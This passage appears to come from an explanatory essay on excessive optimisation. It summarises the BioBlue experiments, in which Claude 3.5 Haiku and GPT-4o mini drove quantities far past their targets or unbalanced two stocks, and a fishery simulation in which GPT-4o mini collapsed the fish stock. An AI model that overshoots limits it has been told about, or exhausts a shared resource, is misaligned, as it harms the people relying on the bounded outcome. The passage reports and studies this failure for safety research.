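Another way to look for excessive optimisation is to give a model a goal that it can overshoot. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can keep a quantity near a target, much as a body regulates its temperature. They used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four simple text-based simulations. Each model did 10 runs of 100 steps in each simulation. At every step, the model saw the whole history and a separate score for each objective.

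With one target, both models largely succeeded. They added to the quantity when random changes pushed it too low and waited when it was too high. With two independent targets, they often began well but later drove one quantity far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for 41 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity until it was more than 200 units too high. In another, it added larger and larger amounts. At step 99 it added 325 units and ended nearly 11,000 above the target. That addition earned 325 points, but the penalty for being too high was about 110,000.

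Another simulation had no upper target. The model divided up to 10 units per step between two stocks, and each extra unit earned less as a stock grew. The model also lost points if the stocks became unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first stock from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units in one stock and 154 in the other. By the reward formula, this run earned about 254 points before penalties, while an even division would have earned 337. The penalty for unequal stocks was 460 points at the last step alone.

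These models' behaviour enormously reduced their total score, so they were not maximising it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models may have copied patterns in their own earlier actions or defaulted to treating more as better. Whatever the cause, a model can overshoot its goal's upper limit even when it has correct information about that limit.

The researchers selected the published extracts to illustrate types of failure, and they give no overall failure rates. The results may also be weak evidence about stronger models. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a simulated fishery in which GPT-4o mini took so many fish that the stock collapsed within two months, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for the full 12 months.

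If stronger models do stick to their targets better, limiting capability would make this kind of failure more likely. Marklund and colleagues' proof concerns harm that takes great competence, and their safe alternative is an agent too incompetent to affect much. But a weak model that controls a large budget or a power station can do serious damage just by repeating the wrong action.
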